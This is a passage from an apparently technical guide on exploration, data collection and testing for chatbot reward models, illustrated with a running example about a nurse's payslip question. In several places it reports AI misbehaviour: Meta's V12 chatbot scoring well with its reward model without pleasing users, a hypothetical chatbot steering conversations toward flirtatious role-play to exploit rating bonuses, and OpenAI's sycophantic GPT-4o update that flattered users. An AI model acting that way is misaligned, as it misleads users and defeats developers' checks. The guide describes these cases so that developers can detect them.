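The last plan's advantage is that a program labels 1,500 of the pairs at almost no cost, but the reward model would learn from those pairs only to prefer the response with the right figure. It would have to learn everything else that makes an answer useful to the nurse, such as explaining the premium clearly and telling her whom to contact, from the 500 pairs labeled by specialists. A developer who can't afford all 500 might do better to buy 100 and use them to measure how badly the chatbot handles payslips before moving any more of the budget.

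## Showing users exploratory responses

Synthetic prompts add new questions, but if the same chatbot answers them all, the answers may still share its mistakes. Both answers to the nurse in Lille, for example, relied on the same repealed rule. Exploration shows users responses that the system wouldn't normally pick, so they immediately judge a wider range of responses. It changes the mix of prompts only later, and only if better answers bring in people who had stopped asking or never started.

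### Random alternatives and side-by-side comparisons

In the simplest design, the system replaces its usual response with a random alternative in a small share of turns, say 1%, and records whether the user gives it a thumbs-up. The alternative might come from another model, from different instructions, or from the same model at a higher temperature, which makes its word choice more random. A user who gets a worse answer can't know that a better one was available. A single rating also doesn't make a preference pair, because the user never saw the usual response.

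Showing the usual response and the alternative side by side avoids both problems. The user's choice produces a preference pair directly, and the user can still read the usual response. But the developer has to pay to generate two responses, and the user has to read both. The system should randomise which response appears on the left, since some people will favour one side out of habit.

Public arenas such as Chatbot Arena and compar:IA show users two responses from different models in a pool. A company can do the same by adding an older version of its chatbot, or another company's open model, to its own pool. Two different models are less likely to make the same mistake than one model answering twice, but their training text may largely overlap.

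In longer conversations, each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next turn. When Nie and colleagues compared a new model with its predecessor before release, annotators chatted with both at once and judged the two replies at every turn. The system then continued from one of the replies at random, regardless of which the annotator preferred. If it had always continued from the preferred reply, the history could have come mostly from one model and favoured that model in later comparisons, because models imitate earlier replies. For example, if annotators preferred the new model's reply 70% of the time, independently at each turn, the first three replies would all come from the new model in 34% of conversations and from the old one in 3%. With a random choice, both figures are 12.5%. However, annotators then have to continue from the reply they liked less half the time, which is reasonable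 to ask of paid staff but harder to impose on customers.

### Choosing a pair by uncertainty

Random alternatives use up many judgements on comparisons whose results the reward model can already predict. To find the comparisons it can't predict, a developer can train an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random settings. Their predictions tend to be similar where the data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several rules for picking two responses from a set of candidates.

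Suppose the chatbot writes three answers to the nurse. Answer A states the repealed rule clearly, B states it less clearly, and C states the current rule. Five reward models each score A at 2.0 and B at 1.5. Their scores for C differ (0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 2.5 and 2.5) but average 1.5, the same as B's. The table shows how often each rule would send each pair for judgement.

| Rule | A and B | A and C | B and C |
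|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Boltzmann exploration | 39.7% | 39.7% | 20.7% |
| Infomax | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Boltzmann exploration gives higher-scoring responses a better chance. It draws two different responses using the probabilities

$$q_n=\frac{e^{r(x,y_n)/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{r(x,y_m)/\tau}},$$

where $r$ is the score from a single reward model (here the average of the five) and $\tau$ sets how strongly scores matter. The table uses $\tau=1$. Because B and C have the same average score, they get the same chance, although only C's quality is in doubt.

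Infomax has each reward model predict the probability that one response beats the other, then picks the pair whose predictions vary most across models. The standard deviation is 0.22 for B and C, 0.21 for A and C, and zero for A and B. Infomax therefore compares B with C, even though all five models already rate B below A. Double Thompson sampling draws one reward model at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then redraws until another model gives a different one. Three models rank A highest and two rank C highest, so it compares A with C, and that judgement could change which answer the nurse gets.

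Rules based on optimism add a bonus for uncertainty to each response's average score. With a bonus of one standard deviation, C rises from 1.5 to 2.4 and overtakes A. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) place exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) in this family. XPO's bonus steers the policy towards responses whose scores are uncertain, instead of choosing among responses the policy has already written. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes another variant, which keeps an ensemble of chatbots and draws one for each prompt to write both responses.

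An ensemble need not be expensive. Asghari and colleagues attach 100 pairs of small networks to one shared language model, which adds less than 5% to its size. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoid ensembles altogether in a video recommender. They take the list of numbers $\phi$ that the network's last layer produces for an example and calculate its uncertainty as

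$$v=\sigma^2\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi,\qquad \Sigma=\epsilon I+\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over the training examples, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and $\sigma^2$ sets the scale. The uncertainty is large when an example points in a direction that few training examples share. If 100 examples point one way and four point at right angles to them, a new example along the second direction has about five times the standard deviation. To choose $\sigma^2$, they trained five separate models and roughly matched the spread of their predictions.

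All these measures can miss errors that the reward models share. If every model has learned from the same skewed judgements to give C a low score, their scores will show no uncertainty about it. And if the chatbot never writes C, no rule for choosing among its answers can select it.

### Asking for answers that differ

One remedy is to change how the chatbot writes the candidate responses. It usually writes each one independently, so its most common kind of answer can fill the whole set. Negatively correlated sampling makes a response less likely to be included if the set already contains a similar one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this by giving one model a short prompt to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values".

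They measured variety along two dimensions from international surveys of values: traditional to secular, and survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. For everyday requests, sets of four independently written responses included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. The new prompt raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

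A lack of variety among candidate responses limits what a model can learn. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, a public preference dataset, and compared three sources of candidate responses: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. A judge based on GPT-4o chose the response closer to a given value. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sources beat their original versions on that value about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on the negatively correlated samples won about 70% to 90% of the time.

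Asking one model for variety worked much better than mixing 21 models, which is a reason for caution about relying on random model pairs. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, and it was given the value to look for. The experiment therefore shows that the data contained a learnable contrast, but it doesn't measure whether real users would be happier.

The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. In the first turn, each annotator saw three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary Llama response. Including an ordinary response would make sense in a live product too, because users would still get roughly the answer they would have had otherwise.

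The nurse's problem is a factual error, so diverse values wouldn't help. A developer could ask for answers based on different legal sources, but that might lead a model that hasn't learned the current rule to make one up. Generating one of the candidates with access to up-to-date legislation seems more promising.

### What to record

For every exploratory turn, the developer should store:

- the conversation so far and every candidate response, including those the user didn't see;
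- the probability of showing the response or pair that the user saw;
- the model version, instructions and sampling settings behind each candidate, with the probability that the model gave to its text;
- the task label that the system assigned at the time, and the exploration rate for that task;
- each response's position on the screen, whether the system asked for a judgement, and whether the user gave one.

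The probability of showing a response is the most important entry, because the developer needs it for inverse propensity weighting and may be unable to reconstruct it later. When a user sees two responses, the entry has to be the probability of showing that pair. In the table above, Boltzmann exploration picks A and B together 39.7% of the time. Multiplying their separate probabilities of 0.45 and 0.27 would give only 12%, because this ignores that the rule draws without replacement and can pick the two in either order.

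Infomax and double Thompson sampling each give two of the three pairs zero probability, so reweighting cannot recover how users would have judged A against B. The developer can fix this by choosing a random pair in a tenth of exploratory turns, which gives every pair a probability of at least 3.3%. The drawback is that some judgements go to comparisons that the reward models have already settled.

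### Exploration rates in the running example

Suppose each of the 1,000,000 prompts in the running example is one turn, and one user in ten answers a comparison request. The table compares a uniform exploration rate of 1% with rates that give each task 2,000 exploratory turns.

| Task | Turns | Exploratory turns at 1% | Judgements | Rate for 2,000 exploratory turns | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
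| Everyday questions | 500,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.4% | 200 |
| Writing | 300,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 0.67% | 200 |
| Coding | 150,000 | 1,500 | 150 | 1.33% | 200 |
| Document summaries | 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| Tax and legal forms | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 20% | 200 |

At the uniform rate, forms get ten judgements. If users were equally likely to choose either response, the measured win rate would have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so the developer would learn almost nothing. Raising the rate for forms to 20% gives 200 judgements and reduces the standard error to 3.5 points. Both plans use 10,000 exploratory turns, but the second makes someone with a form fifty times as likely to get an exploratory response as someone with an everyday question.

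Even the 20% rate yields far fewer than the 2,000 pairs per task that the developer wanted. If users respond to one exploratory turn in ten, collecting 2,000 judgements on forms would take 20,000 such turns, twice the number of form prompts in the log. For rare tasks, exploration can supplement paid annotation but can hardly replace it.

When exploration rates differ between tasks, the logged probabilities are needed to estimate the overall win rate. Suppose the exploratory response wins 40% of comparisons on the four larger tasks and 70% on forms. The raw win rate across the 1,000 judgements is 46%. Weighting each judgement by one over its exploration rate lowers this to 40.3%, the win rate for the log's actual mix of tasks. The weight is 250 for everyday questions and 5 for forms.

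The system also has to recognise the task before it answers, and small errors matter when the rates differ this much. If the classifier mistakes 2% of everyday questions for forms, 10,000 of them get the 20% rate. The exploratory turns labelled as forms then include 2,000 everyday questions, as many as there are real forms. The sixth task still gets no exploratory turns because it has no prompts.

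### Tests with simulated judges

Theorists evaluate exploration methods by their regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. They have proved that Thompson sampling and optimism have lower regret than always choosing the option that currently looks best. Su and colleagues point out that these proofs may not apply to commercial systems, where feedback is noisy and delayed and some of the assumptions cannot be tested.

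The language-model experiments closest to preference training use a larger reward model in place of people. Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to write 100 candidates for each prompt, and a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro to judge the selected pairs. Double Thompson sampling needed roughly a tenth as many pairs to match the performance that passive selection reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor. Like human raters, the simulated judge was inconsistent, and when it judged the same pair twice, its verdicts matched only 62% of the time on average.

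Those experiments trained only the reward model, while Asghari and colleagues also trained the policy. They started from a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and used 200,000 unique training prompts on topics including writing, coding and science. In their baseline, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. The online versions updated both the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 judgements. The ordinary online version sent a random two of sixteen responses for judgement, and the exploring version sent the pair with the most uncertain outcome.

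The exploring version needed fewer than 20,000 judgements to match the baseline's result with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes partly from online training and partly from exploration. The paper's figure of a thousandfold reduction at a million judgements is extrapolated from fitted curves, well beyond the range of the experiment.

The exploring version's rule is essentially infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in the earlier study. Asghari and colleagues don't include double Thompson sampling in their comparison. One possible reason infomax did better here is that a constantly improving policy produces fewer poor candidates, so fewer judgements are wasted on them.

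Simulated judges answer every request, never leave for a competitor and aren't harmed by bad advice. Their choices also exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the trained reward models assume. Savings with real users could therefore be smaller. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of informative prompts to future work, so their results don't cover correcting a skewed mix of tasks.

### Live tests in recommender systems

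Recommender systems offer evidence from real users, although the users judge videos instead of written answers. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on Facebook Watch, a video service. For four weeks, some users got exploratory videos in about 6% of the places in their feed. The team also trained two ranking models on equal amounts of data, but only one was given data from exploration. Combining the two conditions gave four groups of users. The table shows how engagement changed relative to the group with neither exploratory videos nor the model trained on exploration data.

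| | Users saw no exploratory videos | Users saw exploratory videos |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without exploratory data | Baseline | −0.53% |
| Model trained with exploratory data | +0.28% | No significant change |

The design measures two effects separately. Showing users exploratory videos, which the model was less certain about, lowered engagement by 0.53%, while what the model learned from them raised it by 0.28%. Only the users who see these videos are exposed to the loss, but everyone can benefit from the better model. If a tenth of users saw them and their data were just as useful, average engagement would rise by about 0.23%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a tenth of users would supply less data. In the group with both conditions, the number of users' strong connections to particular video makers also rose by 3.5%.

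Su and colleagues looked for slower effects on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary A/B test gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, but both groups draw on the same library of videos. When exploration helps a new video find an audience, the control group can watch it too, so the comparison doesn't capture that benefit. The team therefore divided the library as well as the users. For example, 5% of users saw only the 5% of videos assigned to them.

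In the exploring group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. After three months, about 50% more videos had passed each of several popularity thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions, counted only after each video's exploration period had ended. In a separate four-week test, removing a random part of the library reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over time. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by enlarging the useful library. This is plausible, but it combines the results of two experiments, and the second tested only the effect of shrinking the library.

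Su and colleagues also tested a ranking system that used a form of Thompson sampling. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. They suggest that users may have found new interests or liked fresher videos.

A chatbot has no stock of unseen answers to promote, and part of the growth on the video platform came from creators making more videos that found viewers, so the effect on Facebook Watch's ranking model is the closer comparison. A developer could reproduce Facebook Watch's four groups by training two chatbots on equal numbers of preference pairs, one set with exploratory responses and one without, and serving each chatbot with and without further exploration. If the developer instead trained a single new chatbot on everyone's data, users who had seen exploratory responses and users who hadn't would both get the benefit,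 so comparing them would not reveal it.

The live chatbot tests that Nie and colleagues report compare finished models, sets of training prompts, training losses and image generation, but none isolates the effect of exploration. The tests usually ran for seven days, which would probably be too short anyway, because judgements of exploratory responses help users only after the developer has trained and released another model.

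### When a rating reveals the task

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings need care when tasks have different exploration rates. At Meta, the share of positive ratings varied so much by task (such as romantic role-play or image generation) that a model could predict ratings from the task alone. The models that Nie and colleagues trained to predict ratings also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

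Suppose users rate 10,000 usual responses and 1,000 exploratory ones, and the developer shows exploratory responses much more often for image generation than for role-play.

| | Role-play: ratings | Role-play: positive | Images: ratings | Images: positive | All ratings: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual responses | 9,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 60% | 87.0% |
| Exploratory responses | 100 | 92% | 900 | 65% | 67.7% |

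The exploratory responses do better on both tasks but look 19 points worse overall, because most of them are in the task where people give fewer positive ratings. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing the two kinds of response within each task avoids it, as does weighting by the logged probabilities. Side-by-side comparisons also avoid it, because both responses answer the same prompt.

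If a developer trains on the raw ratings anyway, the policy could exploit the difference in ratings between tasks. A constant bonus for role-play would be harmless if the policy couldn't change the task. But a chatbot can turn an ordinary conversation flirtatious, and a reward model that had learned to recognise role-play would reward it for doing so.

### Who gets the worse answers, and who judges them

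Exploration gives some users worse answers in order to improve the answers later users get. If 80% of the usual answers are acceptable but only 70% of the exploratory ones are, replacing the usual answer with an exploratory one in 10,000 turns produces about 1,000 more bad answers. Showing both answers side by side reduces the harm because the usual answer remains available, but a nurse who sees one correct and one incorrect answer may still follow the incorrect one if it reads better.

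Such a trade is easy to defend for birthday messages but much harder for medication doses, suicidal thoughts, legal deadlines or figures on a tax return. A chatbot that can send money or delete files shouldn't experiment with those actions. Excluding high-stakes requests conflicts with the 20% rate for forms in the running example. A developer could explore only the layout and tone of answers about forms, after checking that the figures match. To explore the substance, the developer can generate varied answers to logged prompts and pay specialists to judge them. This widens the range of responses in the data without any user acting on an untested one.

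Excluding high-stakes requests leaves a gap in the exploratory data, so the developer should record which ones the system excluded. The classifier that identifies these requests will miss some, especially when an ordinary question turns serious halfway through a conversation. It seems wise to stop exploring for the rest of a conversation once a high-stakes subject comes up.

Users who agree to have their chats logged haven't thereby agreed to receive answers that the system rates lower. Developers should tell users about exploration in plain language and let them turn it off without losing other features. Labelling each exploratory response would be more transparent, but it might also change how people judge the response. In side-by-side comparisons, users can already see the experiment because they are asked to compare two responses. Letting people opt out brings back some self-selection,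 because the data will lack the judgements of those who do.

The users who answer comparison requests are also self-selected. A hobbyist may enjoy comparing two answers, while a nurse on her break may pick one at random or close the window. To measure the effect of this selection, a developer could offer a small payment to a random subset of users. Suppose the payment raises the share who answer from 10% to 40%, and the exploratory response's win rate falls from 55% to 48%. A developer relying on unpaid judgements would then have preferred the wrong response.

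One vote per pair of responses may be enough for training when the question is a matter of taste. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs from user traffic, then trained one reward model on only the pairs with unanimous votes and another on every pair, using one vote chosen at random. On test pairs with unanimous votes, the first model was 70.9% accurate and the second 71.0%. But the annotators were judging how engaging the responses were, and Nie and colleagues warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

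## Testing whether a correction worked

By the time a developer has corrected the prompt mix, the annotators have usually had more practice, newer models write the responses, and there are more preference pairs. Any of these changes could explain why the next reward model is better. The test set can also lack the same kinds of prompts as the log, because developers often take their test prompts from it.

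### A test that changes only the prompts

In the running example, a fair test compares two reward models trained from the same base model, with the same settings and 10,000 pairs each. One dataset has prompts in the log's proportions, and the other has 2,000 for each of the five logged tasks. The same chatbots write all the responses, and the same annotators judge them from one shuffled queue without knowing which dataset a pair belongs to. If a tax specialist judges the 2,000 form pairs in the balanced dataset, the specialist must also judge the 100 in the other. The datasets can share 6,000 pairs, so the test needs 14,000 judgements instead of 20,000.

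Training is partly random, so two reward models can differ even when their data have the same mix. A null test measures this variation by comparing two things with no true difference between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs one on two samples from the same model. To test a correction, the developer would draw two datasets in the log's proportions and train a reward model on each. If the two models differ by 3 points on forms, a 3-point gain with the new mix could be due to chance.

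The closest published experiment to this design fine-tuned models on example answers instead of preference pairs. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided English WildChat prompts by date, kind of user and region. They kept the base model, amount of data and training method the same. On each group's prompts, GPT-4o compared a local model, trained on that group's data, with an outside model, trained on another group's data.

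| How they divided the prompts | Local model wins | Outside model wins |
|---|---|---|
| By date | 44% | 37% |
| By kind of user (early or late adopter, light or heavy use) | 87% | 2% |
| By region | 88% | 1% |

The gap for dates is small partly because both models trained on earlier prompts, and the local one also trained on later prompts. The gap for kinds of user is suspiciously large, because by the measure that separated groups best, prompts from different kinds of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods. The local model may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts, which could explain some of this gap. Seegmiller and Preum kept training and test prompts from overlapping, but they don't describe keeping each user's prompts on one side of the split, and they noticed that heavy users often reuse templates. Splitting the data by user, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT,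 would reduce this problem.

A test also has to measure what the annotators judged. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on only the code pairs and another on the whole dataset. On the coding part of JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick out correct answers, the code-only model scored 54.8% and the other scored 71.4%. The researchers had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style, but JudgeBench counts only correctness. The code dataset was also less than a quarter of the size of the full one, and the scores fit a test with only 42 coding questions, which makes the difference 23 right answers against 30. The result therefore doesn't show that code prompts make a reward model worse at code.

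### How many test pairs each task needs

If a reward model's accuracy is $a$ on $n$ independent test pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy, 100 test pairs give a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way. A 5-point margin takes 323 pairs, and a 3-point margin takes about 900. Each task needs this many pairs of its own, however rare it is in the log, so 5-point margins for all five logged tasks take 1,615 pairs.

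Comparing two reward models takes fewer pairs if both score the same ones, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this kind of paired comparison. If only the new model is right on a fraction $b$ of the pairs, and only the old one on a fraction $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

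Suppose the old model is right on 70% of pairs, the new one is right on 75%, and exactly one of them is right on 20%. Testing both models on the same set of about 620 pairs would then give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With separate test sets, each model would need about 1,250 pairs.

These margins are too narrow if several prompts come from the same person. Suppose 65 people wrote the 325 form prompts, five each, and results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of $1+4\times0.2=1.8$, and the 5-point margin becomes 6.7 points. The effect can be larger when a test scores several answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. The developer can avoid most of the problem by using only one test prompt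 per person.

Noisy judgements can also hide a real improvement. Nie and colleagues compared a trained reward model with the same model before preference training. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 60.2% on pairs with one randomly chosen vote each, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. If a fraction $e$ of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $1-2e$, so with 30% wrong labels a 10-point gain looks like 4 points. Three votes on each test pair are worth paying for, even where one vote is enough for training. But unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, and creative writing may have few of them, so the developer should also report results for all pairs.

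The table shows invented results for the running example, with 323 test pairs per task.

| | Trained on the log's proportions | Trained on equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 72% | 71% |
| Writing | 70% | 69% |
| Coding | 71% | 72% |
| Document summaries | 66% | 70% |
| Tax and legal forms | 58% | 67% |
| Average weighted by traffic | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Worst logged task | 58% | 67% |
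| Payslips, from outside the log | 56% | 57% |

If the two reward models disagree on 20% of the pairs in each task, the margin of error is about 5 points for the change in a single task and 3 points for the change in the average. The 9-point gain on forms is therefore clear, but the small loss in the average could be noise. A developer who saw only the average would conclude that the new mix did nothing. Accuracy on payslips barely changes because neither dataset contains any payslip pairs.

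The lowest of several noisy task scores is usually below that task's true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 70% on all five tasks, with 100 test pairs each, the lowest measured score would average about 65%. The developer should therefore score the apparent worst task again on fresh pairs before moving any budget.

An overall ranking of chatbots averages over tasks, so it can differ a lot from the ranking for a particular task. Jung and colleagues ranked the models on Arena separately for each of their 53 mid-level categories. The correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for server and storage questions, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

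### Test prompts from outside the log

Developers usually hold back a random part of the log for testing. This can reveal that a reward model has memorised its training data, but it can't reveal what the log lacks, because the held-back prompts passed through the same selections as the rest. If tasks missing from the log make up a fraction $m$ of what people need, the accuracy that matters is

$$A=(1-m)\,A_{\text{log}}+m\,A_{\text{missing}},$$

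and the held-back prompts measure only $A_{\text{log}}$. With $A_{\text{log}}=70\%$ and $m=10\%$, the true figure could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, and no number of extra logged prompts would narrow that range.

The developer needs a second test set from another source. Commissioned prompts, such as shift workers' questions about their own payslips, are the quickest to get. Another product, such as a payroll helpline, can supply questions that people really asked, with their permission. Both sources may miss people who avoid chatbots. To reach them, the developer could pay 300 non-users to keep a week-long diary of every question they took to a colleague, a search engine or an office. The nurse in Lille asked a colleague about her shifts, so her question would be in the diary although it never reached a log. The diaries would probably give only a few questions for each rare task, so the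 developer would use them to find missing tasks and then commission about 323 prompts for the most important ones.

A reward model can score lower on outside prompts for reasons other than a gap in the log. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference data from other sources and warns that these datasets differ in several ways at once. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, while preferred responses average 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. The annotators' instructions may differ too, so the paper doesn't attribute the drop in accuracy to any one cause.

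For the payslip test, the developer can remove some of these differences by having the usual chatbots write the responses and the same specialists judge both payslips and forms. To account for how people write when paid, the developer can also commission prompts for a task already in the log, such as forms. Suppose the reward model trained on equal shares is right on 67% of logged form pairs, 62% of commissioned form pairs and 57% of commissioned payslip pairs. About half of the 10-point gap between logged forms and payslips then probably comes from commissioning, and the other half from the task.

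The developer also has to keep the outside prompts, and any others by the same writers, out of the training data. Otherwise the second test set gradually becomes another held-out split of that data.

### Meta's twelfth version

Before releasing a new version of Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues have the new model and its predecessor answer the same prompts, and count how often a reward model prefers the new one. Some prompts come from users, and others come from internal conversations that staff and contractors held with the chatbot. V12, the overfitted version from November 2024, won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal conversations. A second reward model, which reads both responses together, also favoured V12 on user traffic, in 66.8% of comparisons. The internal prompts therefore exposed a problem that a second reward model would have missed on user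 traffic alone.

The live test lasted a week. Meta typically gives each version in such a test about 10% of traffic. With V12, engagement breadth was 0.05% higher (95% interval about −0.4% to +0.5%) and depth was 2.9% lower (−5.6% to −0.2%). The interval for depth only just excludes zero. The previous version had raised depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the overfitting to reinforcement learning, which had pushed V12 towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably. They now treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning and aim for a win rate of about 60%, and no more than 65%.

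Their results for all eight versions released after launch allow a rough check of that limit.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% (unclear) | +3.5% (unclear) |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% (unclear) |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
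| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% (unclear) | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% (unclear) | +5.0% |

"Unclear" means the 95% interval includes zero. The 65% limit fits these results poorly, since the two versions with the largest gains in breadth, V11 and V14, both exceeded it on user traffic. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but V14 did so only under the reward model that reads both responses together, which gave 64.0%.

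The win rate on internal conversations separates the versions better. All five versions that scored at least 57% there had a clear gain in breadth, and the three at about 50% or below did not. This pattern may be a coincidence, since it was found after the fact in only eight results. The versions also differed in features such as image generation. Still, it makes sense that prompts from a second source would be more informative, because a win rate on user traffic partly measures how closely the chatbot has fitted its own reward model.

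Training on predictions of users' approval may also have contributed to V12's failure, which Meta's team cites as one reason for keeping those predictions out of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues also mention heavy use of emojis, although the share of responses containing one barely changed, from 15.9% in V11 to 16.7% in V12. This one case shows that a chatbot can score well with its reward model without pleasing users. To find out which change was responsible or where a safe limit lies, Meta would have to retrain V12 several times, changing one thing each time.

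### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

The September reward model had poor accuracy on Meta's October judgements, and later models also did poorly on later batches. The table gives their figures, again on ready-made conversations.

| Reward model trained on data up to | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
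| November | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on new batches was even lower for conversations that annotators held themselves, between 50.0% and 54.6%, which is little better than guessing. Retraining raised it to between 62.8% and 66.9%.

The batches were 25 to 41 days apart, so a reward model for this product needed fresh judgements about once a month. Adding them did little harm to accuracy on older data. On September's pairs, accuracy rose from 72.5% for the reward model trained only up to September to 74.2% for the final one.

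The September model did no worse on December's batch than on October's, whereas a steadily drifting mix of tasks should have made it worse over time. These results therefore don't show that the mix has to change every month. Seegmiller and Preum found a gradual change in WildChat, where prompts became less similar and outside models lost more often as the time lag grew. Meta's sudden drop may be due more to new responses or new questions for annotators.

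A developer can separate these causes by reweighting the new batch to the old shares of each task. If accuracy recovers, the mix of tasks was the problem. If it stays near 57%, the developer can have the current annotators judge old prompts with new responses, and new prompts with responses from the old chatbot. A sensible routine would be to score about 323 new pairs from each major task every month and buy more training data wherever accuracy has fallen by more than 5 points. The target shares can change less often, when traffic or outside evidence shows that people's needs have changed.

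### What an A/B test on current users misses

If the nurse gave up on the chatbot last year, she won't be in this month's A/B test, even though the new model might answer her question correctly. People who never tried the chatbot are missing too, so a correction designed for missing users can look useless in the test even if it would help them.

Short tests also under-represent occasional users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes about 150 of them, and two-thirds of those are heavy users, compared with half of all users. In the paper's model, doubling the length of a test only halves the bias. By the same reasoning, someone who uses a chatbot on one day in thirty has only a 21% chance of appearing in a week-long test. Many people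 with a tax form to fill in may use a chatbot that rarely.

The researchers' proposed statistical correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. They consider this assumption reasonable for most product changes. But correcting the prompt mix is supposed to make people return for tasks they had abandoned, so the assumption would fail if the prompt correction worked.

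Approval from test users can also mislead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. One of the changes was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests hadn't measured sycophancy in enough detail and that it should have given more weight to the testers' doubts.

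Following users for longer would catch some effects that a one-week test misses. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet still lose value because users leave. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a four-week test on a job-matching site, with user loss as the main outcome. Users counted as lost if they had been active before the test and never returned during it. The researchers also checked that keeping job seekers didn't drive away companies.

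For a chatbot, the developer could do the same by task. They would group everyone who asked about a form in the three months before the test, whatever they asked later, and compare how many in each arm came back with another form. Choosing the group in advance matters because the new model might encourage less confident people to try a form. Comparing only those who ask during the test would then mix a change in the model with a change in who is asking.

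Such a test needs about 1,370 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the return rate from 30% to 35%. If one tax adviser wrote 4,000 of the 10,000 form prompts in the running example, at most 6,000 other people wrote the rest, and an arm with 10% of traffic would contain no more than about 600 of them. The developer would have to split all the form users between the two models or wait for more to arrive. Return rates are also ambiguous, since people who have finished their form have no reason to come back. Comparing the arms accounts for this only if both models are equally likely to finish the job, so the developer should also ask a sample of users whether the answer solved their problem.

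To include people who stopped using the chatbot or never tried it, the developer has to recruit them. For example, it could pay 3,000 former users and non-users to visit once with a real question, randomly give each person the old or the new model, and count how many return without pay over the next three months. The payment would attract some people who wouldn't otherwise have come, but it would affect both groups equally.

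### Warning signs

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track the distribution of reward scores, disagreement between judges, and responses that score highly but do poorly in independent checks. The table adds signs specific to a skewed prompt mix.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
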